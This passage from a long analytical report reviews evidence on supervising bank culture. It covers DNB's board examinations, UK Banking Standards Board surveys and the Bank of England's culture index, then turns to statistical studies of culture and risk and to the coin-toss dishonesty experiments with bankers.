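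The two groups also differed on pay and targets. One of Beunza and Rahanjam's interviewees believed that banks had learned not to put relentless pressure on staff to hit financial targets, and credited the BSB. A compliance officer at an asset manager told Kokkinis and Keller of knowing many people whose firms still displayed sales rankings on a screen. The difference may partly reflect the types of firm, since Kokkinis and Keller's sample reached well beyond banking. People connected with the BSB also had more reason to believe that its work had succeeded.

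Even when senior managers sincerely wanted change, it did not always reach the people below them. One chief people officer told Kokkinis and Keller about a "sticky middle permafrost" of managers who agreed with the firm's stated purpose but still had to deliver its results. Some Dutch bankers complained that DNB's examiners rarely looked beyond the level just below the board. One of these bankers thought middle managers were the people who really change a bank.

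DNB's findings had mixed effects on boards. Conley and colleagues heard of a board member who was openly angry about DNB's report, yet two years later the firm had made the proposed changes. At another firm, DNB returned and found little change and lasting resentment. In a third case, DNB persuaded a chief executive to leave. He later thanked DNB, because he had known he was wrong for the job but had not found a graceful way to leave. Most examinations were less eventful. Some bankers said DNB had found nothing wrong with their culture, so they had changed nothing.

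A lawyer who advised many boards said supervisory boards now asked management harder questions, and credited DNB with the change. Another adviser had seen behaviour change in the boardrooms of two banks but thought worry about public opinion might explain it. Conley and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the programme worked.

Elsewhere, authorities have rarely punished firms for their culture as such. Kokkinis and Keller note that the FCA has never brought an enforcement case based directly on poor culture. In Australia, a law in force since 2001 lets prosecutors establish a company's guilt by proving that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A contributor to the Starling Insights collection, who had opposed the law, said that prosecutors had never used it.

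### Whether people spoke candidly

Many Dutch directors believed that DNB could use what they said against them personally. "Every meeting with the DNB is part of my Fit and Proper," one banker said, referring to DNB's tests for senior posts. DNB's examiners told Conley and colleagues that the culture examinations had no direct connection with these tests, though some admitted that concerns might reach other supervisors through routine contact. Conley and colleagues call the belief in a direct link a misperception. One examiner said that a culture examination might lead DNB to test a director again, but that this had never happened.

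This fear may have made the examinations more effective and the interviews less honest. The lawyer who credited DNB with changing supervisory boards thought that far less would have changed without the fear. But directors who expect an examiner's notes to affect their careers have good reason not to mention a quarrel on the board. Conley and colleagues wondered whether trust would grow more easily if DNB ruled out sanctions, but conceded that no supervisor could keep quiet about serious concerns over a director.

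Boards also prepared for the meetings that DNB observed. One chief executive recalled telling his colleagues during such a meeting that they were "acting weird". His board had settled its disagreements beforehand because he expected the examiners to mistake them for dysfunction, although DNB regards open disagreement as healthy. A consultant said that clients postponed sensitive subjects until the observers had gone.

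Other bankers thought that nobody could keep up a performance for long. One said that his board forgot about the observers after five minutes. Both accounts could be true, because taking a subject off the agenda is much easier than acting out of character for three hours. Examiners might therefore see how directors normally talk to one another and still miss the subjects that divide them most.

In Britain, the BSB won firms' trust by promising never to rank them publicly. One of Beunza and Rahanjam's interviewees said a chief executive needed an outside survey because "everybody manages up", so staff soften bad news on its way to the top. Interviews with executives have the same problem, because executives may not know what their staff have kept from them.

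Nearly all of Kokkinis and Keller's interviewees gave examples of poor culture, though often from a previous employer. Kokkinis and Keller took these examples, and the interviewees' tone of voice, as signs of candour. But people risk little by criticising a firm they have left, and the behaviour they describe may be years out of date.

One supervisor in the Starling Insights collection acknowledged that people say what they think a supervisor wants to hear. The supervisor proposed using technology to question very large numbers of staff and discard the most extreme answers. That would reduce the influence of flatterers and people with a grudge, but it could also exclude the few employees who had seen serious wrongdoing.

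### Whether attention lasted

Supervisors in several countries traced their interest in culture to a crisis or scandal. Mirea Raaijmakers, an organisational psychologist who helped set up DNB's programme, says in the Starling Insights collection that every country adopting some of DNB's work had felt "some kind of pain". She thinks the pain is no longer great enough to make people act. She also says DNB found it hard to extend its detailed examinations to more firms, although an annual screening of risks helped.

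DNB's current chair of supervision, Steven Maijoor, is more cautious about the work itself. In his contribution to Starling Insights, he says he is "reluctant" to assess top managers' personal styles and how board members interact, because such assessments are hard to connect to DNB's legal powers and its concern with soundness. Yet board interactions were central to the examinations DNB began in 2010.

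Maijoor will still talk privately to a chief executive about how he or she runs the board. He also watches for formal arrangements that could discourage staff from speaking up, such as having a chief executive who is also the dominant shareholder. His remarks suggest that DNB's leaders are less enthusiastic about its examinations, though they do not mean that DNB has stopped them.

Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wanted to try the Dutch techniques, but policymakers in Washington would not support them, according to an account in the Starling Insights collection. Some opponents argued that culture did not exist if nobody could write a rule about it. The New York officials turned to conferences, speeches and work with academics instead. Conley and colleagues had suspected that DNB's method might depend on the Dutch habit of working by consensus and might not suit other countries.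 The American experience does not settle this, because supervisors there never properly tried the method.

Kokkinis and Keller think British politics is turning against this kind of supervision. They fear that culture will "take a back seat" now that the FCA has dropped its diversity and inclusion agenda and has a secondary objective to support growth and international competitiveness. They want the FCA to set concrete measures, such as the share of variable pay that depends on non-financial goals, and to make its own judgements about firms' cultures. Clearer measures would make it easier to notice if the FCA gave culture less attention, but nobody has shown that the ones they propose would identify the firms where misconduct is most likely.

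Beunza and Rahanjam's interviewees were more hopeful. They pointed out that large banks now had teams working on culture, some with behavioural scientists, so the work could continue without the BSB. But they spoke just before it closed and could not know whether the teams would survive the next round of cost-cutting. The teams also may not do anything useful. Kokkinis and Keller found that firms had turned even the flexible rules on senior managers' accountability into a box-ticking exercise.

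### Why interviews cannot show prediction

Raaijmakers claims that studying behaviour "has a predictive quality" because behavioural problems often exist before an organisation's performance suffers. That may well be true, but these problems are a useful warning only if they are more common at banks that later get into trouble than at banks that don't. If eight out of ten troubled banks had a domineering chief executive, but so did 80 out of 100 banks that stayed out of trouble, having one would not help predict trouble. Supervisors could miss this because they are likely to remember the troubled banks better.

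Knowing how things turned out also affects what people recall, as one supervisor in the Starling Insights collection admitted: "With hindsight it's easier; at the time, it's hard to disentangle."

Interviews are no better at showing that a programme reduced misconduct. A director can say whether the board listens more than it used to, but not how many customers the bank's staff have misled since. A banker who says that a survey or an examination changed the bank has to guess how much larger fines, new accountability rules and public anger would have changed it anyway. None of the three academic studies counted cases of misconduct before and after a programme, or compared banks that took part with similar banks that did not.

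Interviews are much better evidence of how people used a programme and where it failed. The chief executive who admitted that his board settled its arguments before DNB arrived had nothing obvious to gain from saying so. His account shows that a board can hide its disagreements from an observer, but not how many boards do. Praise for the BSB from its own staff deserves less weight, because they had an interest in how people would remember it.

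Conley and colleagues suspected that some of the bankers who declined to be interviewed had had a bad experience with DNB. Their accounts could have shifted the findings in either direction, because their examinations might have been unfair or might have forced a reluctant bank to change.

One banker told Conley and colleagues that his bank already ran regular culture surveys and could use them to predict problems. He may have been right, but testing the claim would require the bank's old survey results and a separate record of its later problems.

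## Statistical studies of whether culture scores predict bad outcomes

Few researchers have had both the culture scores of named banks and a separate record of what later happened at those banks. The BSB had both, and it first compared them after six years of collecting results. Other researchers measured culture from regulators' files, from a survey of three very large banks or from the wording of annual reports. Most of these studies found that better cultures were associated with better outcomes, but only one of them used regulators' enforcement actions as the outcome.

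### The BSB's comparison of scores with outcomes

Wainwright, the BSB's head of data science, matched survey scores with two kinds of public data. One was the number of complaints about banking and credit card accounts, which the FCA collects from firms. The other was the Z-score, a common measure of how close a bank is to insolvency:

Z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

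If a bank earns 1 per cent a year on its assets, has equity worth 7 per cent of them, and has a return with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, its Z-score is (1 + 7) ÷ 0.8, or 10. Its return would have to fall by ten standard deviations, from a profit of 1 per cent to a loss of 7 per cent, to wipe out the equity. A higher Z-score therefore means a safer bank. Wainwright's version used regulatory capital, the cushion that supervisors require, in place of equity.

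He calculated correlations and ran regressions that controlled for firm size. Banks with higher overall survey scores had higher Z-scores and better results on complaints. Z-scores were higher where staff said that the firm respected its risk and compliance teams, followed the spirit of the rules and acted on customer feedback. Complaints were lower where staff believed that senior leaders meant what they said, and where staff did not worry about the consequences of raising a concern.

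This was the direction the BSB had hoped for, and Wainwright called it an encouraging first step. But his article gives no coefficients, margins of error or number of firms, so readers cannot tell how strong the relationships were. It also omits the time between each survey and the outcomes matched with it. Wainwright warned that it is hard to predict how long a firm's actions take to affect its customers or its finances.

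Wainwright also lacked outcome data for several of the small and medium-sized firms, which made up much of the BSB's membership, though the data covered all the large, systemically important ones. Some of the Z-scores described a group's international business, while the survey covered only staff in the UK. A bank with a healthy British branch network and a reckless trading arm in New York would have had a good culture score and a poor Z-score even if the survey worked.

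The choice of statements is another reason for caution. Pairing 36 statements with two outcomes gives 72 possible correlations. If culture had no connection with either outcome, three or four of these would still look statistically significant by chance, on average. They might also appear to form a theme, because staff who think well of their leaders on one question tend to do so on the next. To confirm Wainwright's more specific findings, researchers would need to name the statements in advance and test them on new data.

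Neither outcome measures misconduct directly. Customers complain about crashed apps and closed accounts as well as dishonest selling, and those who have been misled may not find out for years, as Wainwright acknowledged. Complaints about current accounts and credit cards also leave out other products, such as insurance and mortgages. The Z-score is an even less direct measure because it rises with profits. Banks made large profits from payment protection insurance while they were selling it, so the Z-score could have made a bank that was mis-selling look safer than one that wasn't.

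### Why 25 banks are too few

So few firms took part that the BSB would have struggled to show that its scores predicted anything, even with perfect outcome data. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Researchers usually call it significant at the 5 per cent level if, with no real relationship, chance would produce one at least as strong in either direction less than 5 per cent of the time. With fewer firms, a correlation must be stronger to reach that level, and the table shows the minimum strength for several sample sizes.

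| Independent observations | Smallest significant correlation | Comparable sample |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | The minimum for a BSB benchmark until 2020 |
| 25 | 0.40 | All firms in the BSB's 2017 survey |
| 113 | 0.18 | The business units in the Macquarie study |
| 150 | 0.16 | The banks in the Bank of England study |

A correlation of 0.75 would be extraordinary here, because differences in culture scores would then account for more than half of the variation in the outcome, and size, products, customers, the economy and luck would account for the rest. Wainwright sensibly allowed for the size of the firms, which raises the minimum correlation for seven firms to about 0.81.

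A small study could miss a weaker relationship. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 25 firms would have only about a 30 per cent chance of finding a significant result. It would need about 85 firms to have an 80 per cent chance, and the BSB never surveyed more than 31 in a year. Significant results from small samples also overstate the relationship. With 25 firms, a true correlation of 0.3 can produce a significant result only if chance raises the measured figure to at least 0.40.

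Pooling the years helps less than it appears to, because a firm's scores in successive years are not independent. The BSB's seven surveys produced 180 sets of firm results, and 180 independent observations would lower the minimum to about 0.15. But HSBC's scores in 2018 and 2019, for example, come from mostly the same people, in the same branches, under the same executives, so they are closer to one observation than to two.

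The convergence of the BSB's scores by 2019 made it even harder to find a relationship between scores and outcomes. Questions about specific practices may separate firms better. In 2022 the BSB added four questions related to the FCA's Consumer Duty, including whether customers could cancel a product as easily as they could get it. When the FSCB, as the BSB was then called, announced that year's results, it reported that scores on these questions varied much more between firms than scores on the usual 36 statements. This made the new questions promising for testing whether scores predict bad outcomes, but the BSB closed before it could ask them again.

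### An index built from regulators' records

The Bank of England had a larger sample because it did not need banks to volunteer. Suss, Bholat and colleagues (2021), in *Organisational culture and bank risk*, Staff Working Paper 912, scored about 150 banks and building societies without questioning a single employee. Two of the researchers worked at the Bank and two at the London School of Economics. They used 20 unobtrusive indicators, drawn from six sources that included confidential regulatory data, and sorted them under five headings:

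| Aspect of culture | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Attention to detail | Whether the bank submitted its regulatory data on time and without errors |
| Inclusivity | The mix of genders and ages in senior posts |
| Customer orientation | The number, value and outcomes of customer complaints |
| Risk orientation | Risk weights compared with similar banks, and extra capital required by supervisors |
| Integrity | The frequency and cost of internal fraud, and whistleblowing reports to the Prudential Regulation Authority |

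Most of the index's headings come from the Organisational Culture Profile, an established scheme for describing workplaces. According to Linklaters' *Tools for measuring culture*, Suss and colleagues added risk orientation for banks. The index has no indicators for adaptability, the scheme's other standard heading.

Suss and colleagues converted each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1 and took a simple average, which gives late paperwork the same weight as fraud. A bank that scores 0.9 on 16 indicators and zero on the four most worrying ones averages 0.72, the same as a bank that scores 0.72 on everything. Building societies tended to do better than banks, and the sector's average neither rose nor fell from 2014 to 2020.

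They then tested whether the index forecast a bank's Z-score eight quarters later, controlling for the bank's size, features of its balance sheet and conditions common to all banks in a given quarter. *Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness*, a summary of the paper, reports that an improvement of one standard deviation in culture should reduce risk by 25 per cent. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is roughly the gap between an average bank and one that scores higher than five-sixths of the sector. The finding also held for other time lags and measures of bank risk.

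The study also expresses the result as a 50 per cent higher risk of failure at banks whose culture was two standard deviations below average. This is a difference in estimated risk, not in the number of banks that actually failed. A Z-score measures distance from insolvency, and a bank in the earlier example could raise its score by 25 per cent, from 10 to 12.5, by increasing its equity from 7 to 9 per cent of assets. How much less likely it would then be to fail depends on how often extreme losses occur. If returns followed a normal distribution, a bank with a Z-score of 10 would almost never fail, yet real banks with respectable scores sometimes do.

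### What the index can and cannot predict

The index includes customer complaints, internal fraud and whistleblowing, so a poor score cannot count as evidence that culture predicts any of them. A bank with a lot of fraud automatically gets a low score for integrity. If it also has a lot of fraud two years later, that may show only that fraud persists.

Suss and colleagues use the Z-score as their outcome and conclude, reasonably, that a prudential supervisor can learn something about a bank's soundness from records usually associated with consumer protection. They do not claim that culture measurements predict misconduct, and anyone who cites Working Paper 912 as proof of that has reversed the roles of the variables, because indicators of wrongdoing are inputs to the index. To test the claim with the same data, a researcher could rebuild the index from punctuality and the makeup of senior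 management, leave out every indicator of wrongdoing, and see whether it predicted fraud.

The risk indicators raise a similar difficulty for the Z-score. A risk weight reflects how risky a bank's assets are, and supervisors usually demand extra capital from a bank that already worries them. Both are signs of the riskiness that the index is meant to forecast. The bias could go in either direction, because a bank that has to hold more capital will tend to have a higher Z-score later, which would make the supervisors' warning look mistaken. Rerunning the test without the risk indicators would show how much the result depends on them.

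A bank that is risky today is also likely to be risky in two years, so a supervisor would learn most from comparing banks that have the same Z-score now but different cultures. In their summary, Suss and colleagues list size and balance-sheet characteristics among their controls, but not the bank's current Z-score. Some of those characteristics may capture similar information, but controlling for them doesn't directly compare banks with the same Z-score.

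The influence could also run backwards, because a risky bank may attract people who enjoy risk, and they may then create the culture. Suss and colleagues took this possibility seriously. Measuring culture two years early helps, though it cannot remove a difference between banks that has lasted for a decade. They therefore made two further checks:

- An instrumental-variable estimate relies on something that affects a bank's culture but has no other connection with its risk. If risk still changes along with the part of culture that this outside factor explains, risk is unlikely to be the cause.
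- Coarsened exact matching sorts banks into groups that are alike on the characteristics the researchers can measure, and compares the banks with good and bad cultures inside each group.

Both checks made the researchers more confident that culture affects risk. Matching and instrumental variables are good methods, and most research on this subject does less. But matching cannot account for differences that nobody measured, such as the competence of the chief executive. The instrumental-variable estimate assumes that the factor used to predict culture affects risk only through culture, and the data cannot fully verify this.

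Research on American banks suggests another explanation for the main result. Bangor University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking* (2025) describes a study in which banks took more risk after enforcement actions and class-action lawsuits, especially if they had faced several actions. Punishment did not appear to deter them. If misconduct itself signals or encourages risk-taking, an index that includes fraud and complaints would predict Z-scores whether or not it captured anything deeper about culture. Suss and colleagues believe instead that misconduct and risk-taking both result from the same bad culture. If the rival explanation is right, a supervisor could simply count fraud cases and complaints instead of building an index.

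### Surveys compared with records

Suss and colleagues chose records because they distrust surveys. Their main objection is that staff and managers may try to make a good impression. Even honest employees can give misleading answers, because people who have worked for years in an unusual culture think it is normal. Culture may also shape the answers, so that a survey measures a product of the culture rather than the culture itself. They also objected to sending observers into banks, which is expensive and may change how people behave.

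In the trade press, O'Connor's *Efficacy of staff surveys for measuring culture questioned* covered this part of the paper, telling compliance officers that the research had found surveys "unreliable" and that the conclusions were not the Bank's official view. Suss and colleagues' paper made a stronger case for using records than for the claim that surveys fail. It did not compare how well survey scores and index scores for the same banks forecast the outcome. Suss and colleagues also cited the BSB's survey to support their finding that culture across the sector was stable, since the survey had shown the same thing.

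Records also have weaknesses. The numbers of fraud cases and whistleblowing reports, like the FCA's 2024 incident counts, depend on detection and trust as well as wrongdoing. Suss and colleagues also acknowledge Goodhart's Law, that people adapt to a measure once they know about it, which the FCA had seen with banks' dashboards. A bank that knew its score depended on punctual data submissions could hire more clerks to meet the deadlines without improving its culture. They suggest changing the indicators over time, which makes manipulation harder but also makes years harder to compare.

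Records also reveal little about causes. A board can see from a rise in complaints that something is wrong, but not whether staff are frightened, badly trained or chasing a target. Linklaters therefore recommends combining surveys with records, and cites an article on the FCA's blog with a similar warning. *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture*, a later academic paper, presents records only as a supplement to surveys and describes the research as early-stage.

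The BSB and the Bank of England could have settled some of this together. The BSB had scores for named banks from the largest set of comparable bank surveys in Britain, and the Bank had the regulatory data. When the BSB published its 2021 results, the FSCB said it was working with the Bank to compare the survey with actual outcomes and promised more "over the coming months". Wainwright later described a partnership with the Bank's researchers on a narrower question, whether a firm's culture is united or fragmented and how that relates to its soundness and business results. Neither organisation appears to have published any findings.

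### A survey of 113 business units

Researchers can compensate for the small number of banks by comparing business units within them. Sheedy and Griffin (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, surveyed three banks with at least 30,000 employees each, two based in Australia and one in North America. They received 10,730 anonymous responses from staff in 113 business units. The response rate was 21 per cent at one bank and about 40 per cent at the other two.

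Their questionnaire, the Macquarie University Risk Culture Scale, is narrower than the BSB's. Its 22 questions, grouped into four factors, measure how much priority staff believe their workplace gives to managing risk. Three factors are favourable: whether people value risk management, whether they deal with problems proactively, and whether the immediate manager sets a good example. The fourth, avoidance, is unfavourable and covers ignoring, playing down or excusing problems and breaches of policy.

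The same staff answered 15 questions about behaviour. Some were about their own conduct, such as whether they spoke up or had to bend the rules to get the job done, and others were about colleagues, such as whether they manipulated controls. Avoidance correlated at 0.54 with staff's own undesirable behaviour and at 0.48 with the undesirable behaviour they had seen in colleagues. The sample is large enough that chance is not a plausible explanation for these correlations.

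Sheedy and Griffin then asked how much culture adds to other information about the staff and the bank. They started with personal characteristics such as seniority and appetite for risk, next added the quality of the bank's risk training, systems, pay rules and risk managers, and added culture last. The table shows how much of the variation between individuals each step explained.

| Added to the model | Desirable behaviour | Undesirable behaviour |
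|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | 10% | 7% |
| Training, systems, pay and risk managers | 13% | 21% |
| Culture | 6% | 13% |
| **Total, after rounding** | **28%** | **42%** |

When Sheedy and Griffin reversed the order and put culture ahead of the bank's formal arrangements, culture explained 16 and 33 per cent. The two sets of figures differ so much because culture and formal arrangements overlap, and there is no statistical way to divide the shared part between them. Sensible pay may help create a good culture, or it may result from one. Sheedy and Griffin suggest that formal arrangements work partly through culture, which is believable, but answers collected at a single moment cannot show this.

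The more serious problem is that, as with the BSB's questions about misconduct, all the answers came from the same people in the same survey. The questions also overlap. Staff who said that their unit excused breaches of policy would probably also say that their colleagues failed to take risk management seriously. These correlations show that the questionnaire is internally consistent, which matters to its designers, but they don't show that it predicts anything.

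Contrary to the general pattern, staff who thought their bank valued risk management reported slightly more undesirable behaviour, both their own and their colleagues', once Sheedy and Griffin allowed for the other factors. They found this puzzling and suggested that people who believe risk management matters may notice bad behaviour more readily. If so, answers about misconduct partly measure how alert staff are, and a unit could look worse because its standards were higher.

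The study is more informative about where culture varies. The three banks had similar average scores, such as 2.67 to 2.97 for avoidance on a scale from 1 to 6. But the share of favourable scores on avoidance ranged from 28 to 90 per cent across units, and from 33 to 89 per cent within one bank. That bank's board could have learned almost nothing about its worst unit from a single bank-wide score. Senior staff also described the culture noticeably more favourably than junior staff did, probably because people hide bad news from their superiors.

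Sheedy and Griffin conclude that staff agreed about their unit's culture in about 95 per cent of cases. This is somewhat generous, because their test checks only whether answers vary much less than random ones would. Under a simple version of the test, all the respondents at one of the banks would count as agreeing with one another, even though its units differed widely. The differences between units are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that much of a bank's culture is local to its units.

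That makes business units attractive for testing whether culture scores predict bad outcomes. A bank could survey a hundred units, then count confirmed breaches, disciplinary cases and customer refunds in each over the following years. With 113 units, a correlation of about 0.18 would be statistically significant, though units that share a chief executive and a pay system are not fully independent. The bank would also need to adjust for differences in work, since a trading desk and a payroll office have very different opportunities to break rules.

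Sheedy and Griffin modelled their work on surveys of "safety climate", the priority that employees think their organisation gives to safety, and cite several studies in which such surveys predicted the rate and severity of industrial accidents. This is encouraging evidence that a workplace survey can forecast an outcome that staff did not report in the same questionnaire. Misconduct may still be harder to forecast than accidents, because people who rig a benchmark try to hide it, while injuries are usually noticed within minutes.

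### Culture inferred from documents

Annual reports also allow researchers to study many banks at once. In *Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila (2018) counted words associated with competitive, control, creative and collaborative cultures in the reports of publicly listed American banks. Words such as "fast", "expand" and "win" counted towards a competitive culture, while "monitor" and "competence" counted towards a control culture.

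They compared these counts with the loans the banks made. Borrowers from banks with a mainly competitive culture were 3.0 per cent more likely to have a poor credit rating or none, while those from banks with a mainly controlling culture were 6.6 per cent less likely. The competitive banks also approved more applications, attached fewer conditions to their loans and charged higher interest. Their lending grew faster in good times, and they lost more when conditions were bad. They held less capital and contributed more to risk in the financial system.

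Nguyen and colleagues controlled for differences in business models and in the pay and backgrounds of chief executives. They also found that culture helped explain how American banks changed their lending when Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, a shock that the banks' cultures had not caused. Their study links words to loans and loans to losses. This is more specific than anything in the BSB's analysis because it includes the decisions through which culture might affect losses.

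It is less certain that the words measure culture. Executives and their advisers write annual reports for investors, and a bank that plans to expand will naturally write about expansion. The counts may reflect strategy, which a bank can change quickly, as much as the habits of its staff. And risky lending is a prudential risk rather than a form of misconduct.

*Bank safety culture, risk taking and misconduct* comes closer to testing whether culture scores predict bad outcomes, because it examines enforcement actions. It found that banks with a growth-oriented, risk-taking culture were more likely to face these actions, while banks with a safety-oriented culture were less likely to face them. The result held after corrections for errors in measuring culture, omitted bank characteristics and look-ahead bias, which arises when researchers "forecast" an event using information that was not available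 before it happened.

This statistical study gives the most direct support to the idea that culture helps predict misconduct. It uses an official outcome that the banks did not report themselves, and it compares banks that were punished with banks that were not. But regulators may look harder at fast-growing banks, which also have more opportunities to break the rules even if their staff are no less honest.

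The study tries to establish cause with a state-level measure of culture, on the reasoning that a bank absorbs some of the culture around it. This works only if the state's culture affects enforcement solely through the bank. A state where people tolerate risk might also have a more volatile economy or more lenient officials, and either could change the number of enforcement actions. These problems are common in such research and do not undermine the association itself, but they mean that a bank should not expect to avoid fines by writing a more cautious annual report. The result also does not carry over to the BSB's scores, because it is based on growth and safety and those scores covered very different subjects.

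### How many flagged banks would offend

Serious offenders may be a small minority of banks, which would be a problem even for a supervisor with a working culture test. Suppose that 10 of every 100 banks will commit serious misconduct in the next few years, and that a test correctly identifies 80 per cent of the banks that will offend and 80 per cent of those that won't.

| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
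|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| **Total** | **10** | **90** | **100** |

Only 8 of the 26 flagged banks, or about 31 per cent, go on to offend. The test makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but there are nine times as many innocent banks. The share of flagged banks that offend would be about 7.5 per cent if only 2 per cent of all banks offended, and 80 per cent if half did. The usefulness of a flag therefore depends on how common misconduct is, which nobody knows with any precision.

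The test in the example would still be useful for deciding which banks to examine. A flagged bank is about three times as likely to offend as the average bank, and more than eleven times as likely as one that passed. Examining only the 26 flagged banks, instead of all 100, would reach eight of the ten offenders. Fining the 26 or publishing their names would punish 18 banks that were not going to do anything wrong, while the two offenders that passed might be supervised less closely.

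None of these studies has shown that a culture score can forecast misconduct with 80 per cent accuracy. Even if the BSB's survey had been that accurate, the BSB could hardly have demonstrated it. In the example, the correlation between failing the test and later offending is 0.41, which is only just distinguishable from chance with 25 banks.

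## Experiments on dishonesty and speaking up in banks

Researchers who compare one bank with another can adjust only for the differences they have measured. In an experiment, researchers instead assign people to groups at random, so if the groups then differ in behaviour by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference. Three economists used this method to test whether thinking about work makes bankers cheat, and the BSB used it to test a way to get bank staff to share ideas in meetings.

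### The coin-toss experiment

Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal published their experiment in Nature in November 2014. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks, according to a summary by the University of Zurich, and assigned them randomly to two groups. One group answered questions about work, such as which bank they worked for and how long they had been in the business. The control group answered questions about their leisure time. The work questions were a form of priming, in which researchers bring something to mind and see whether it affects what people do next.

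Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results. Each winning toss was worth about $20, as Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo explain in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), a later attempt to reproduce the original finding. Participants were paid only if they reported at least as many wins as someone drawn from a pilot study. A person who truthfully reported five wins might therefore get nothing, which added to the temptation to lie.

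Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied. An honest person gets eight or more wins about 5 per cent of the time, so among 128 honest people about seven would report totals that look suspicious. A group's total is much more predictable. At the large bank, 61 people answered the questions about work. Honest reporting would have produced about 305 wins, with a standard deviation of 12, but they reported about 355. The 67 people in the control group reported about 346 wins against an expected 335, a difference easily explained by chance.

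The bankers reminded of their work reported an average of 5.82 wins out of ten tosses, and the others reported 5.16. An honest group would lose half its tosses on average, so the bankers reminded of their work reported roughly one in six losing tosses as a win. The average does not show whether a few people lied a lot or many lied a little.

Results from the 80 employees of other banks did not differ statistically from those at the large bank. Cohn and colleagues also ran a very similar experiment with 133 people from other industries, who were no less honest when reminded of their jobs. The researchers concluded that the bankers who took part worked in a business culture that tended to tolerate or promote dishonesty. They did not extend this conclusion to banking in general because their participants were not a random sample of the industry.

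In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal said the key question was whether the culture makes bank employees more dishonest or whether dishonest people choose to work in banks. The experiment helps answer this because both groups consisted of bankers, so a tendency for banks to attract dishonest people would have affected both equally.

It is less clear that the reminder worked through culture. If it had made bankers think that cheating was normal at work, they should also have expected more cheating from their colleagues. Cohn and colleagues tested this by paying a separate group of 142 bankers to predict how many wins bank employees would report. Those reminded of their work did not predict more wins. The reminder did make bankers describe themselves as more materialistic (an average of 4.49 on a seven-point scale, against 3.94 in the control group), so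 it may simply have made them think about money.

The control group of 133 people from other industries reported an average of 5.78 wins, almost as many as the bankers who had been thinking about work. The bankers who had been thinking about leisure were unusually honest. Collins, in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, points out that the original interpretation requires bankers to cheat less than other people to begin with, and he considers the whole result noise.

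### Repeating the test at other banks

Rahwan and colleagues gave the same task to 1,282 people, including staff at a commercial bank in the Asia-Pacific region and another in the Middle East. Their non-bankers were two groups of financial regulators and a cross-section of workers in the Asia-Pacific country. The table shows the average number of wins reported out of ten, with the number of participants in brackets.

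| Group | Control | Reminded of work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank, original experiment | 5.16 (67) | 5.82 (61) | 0.66 |
| Asia-Pacific bank | 5.30 (334) | 5.40 (286) | 0.10 |
| Middle Eastern bank | 5.49 (77) | 5.69 (71) | 0.20 |
| Asia-Pacific workers outside banking | 5.48 (125) | 5.85 (117) | 0.37 |
| Middle Eastern regulators | 5.11 (38) | 5.03 (29) | −0.08 |
| European regulators | 5.26 (109) | 5.22 (96) | −0.04 |

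None of the differences in the new groups was statistically significant, and the largest was among people who did not work in banking. There was some dishonesty at both banks, but thinking about work did not noticeably increase it.

The combined difference at the two new banks was 0.12 wins, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.4, so an effect as large as the original one is unlikely there. But the original estimate was also imprecise, with an interval from just above zero to about 1.3. A true effect of 0.3 would fit both studies, and the gap between their estimates could be due to chance. The new results are better described as lowering the estimate of the effect than as contradicting the original study.

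Rahwan and colleagues offered a top prize of $140 instead of $200. They told participants that the research was about "norms and attitudes among professionals", while Cohn and colleagues had described theirs as a study of life and satisfaction. Rahwan and colleagues tested the effect of these descriptions on American online workers and found no significant difference in reported wins between a misleading description and an incomplete one. Online workers are not bankers, but the result makes the change in description an unlikely explanation for the weaker effect.

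Rahwan and colleagues also checked whether the reminder had worked by asking bankers to complete word puzzles that could have a banking answer. In the Asia-Pacific bank, people reminded of their work gave more banking answers, so the reminder apparently brought banking to mind. In the Middle Eastern bank they did not. Only two of the 71 people reminded of their work there completed "_ _ock" as "stock", while 47 wrote "clock". The researchers suspected that the puzzles suited investment bankers better than the commercial bankers they were testing. Whether the puzzles or the reminder failed in the Middle Eastern bank, the Asia-Pacific result is the stronger evidence against a large effect.

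The choice of banks is a more serious problem. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Many of the institutions worried about what the researchers might find. Rahwan and colleagues therefore expected that only banks with a sound culture had volunteered.

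Cohn and colleagues agreed in their reply that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let their employees participate. They argued that this, together with the procedural differences and the change from an investment bank to a commercial one, meant the new work could not settle whether their finding applied to other institutions or countries.

The criticism that banks with good cultures may be more likely to volunteer is fair, but it also applies to the original experiment, which needed a bank's agreement too. It also makes the original claim hard to refute, because the effect is taken as evidence of a bad culture, while its absence can be explained by saying that the bank's culture was good enough for it to volunteer. To test the claim, researchers would need to measure each bank's culture separately before the coin toss.

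Rahwan and colleagues offered some indirect evidence that banking cultures differ between countries. In the original study, members of the public expected bankers to report about as many wins as prisoners, and significantly more than doctors. In the Asia-Pacific country, people expected 6.3 wins from bankers, 6.2 from prisoners and 6.0 from doctors, differences small enough to be due to chance. The bankers' actual average was 5.3, so people had underestimated their honesty. But a profession's reputation is weak evidence about its culture, and the original survey covered only men visiting a municipal office, while the later one covered both sexes.

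### Breakout rooms at Citi

The BSB's best-documented trial was about speaking up. In 2021 it worked with Citi and the Centre for Responsible Leadership, a research centre at Imperial Business School, to test a small change to online meetings among senior staff in one of Citi's control functions. According to the FSCB, as the BSB was by then called, many of these staff sought support for a new idea in private before mentioning it in a meeting, because they feared for their reputations if managers disliked it.

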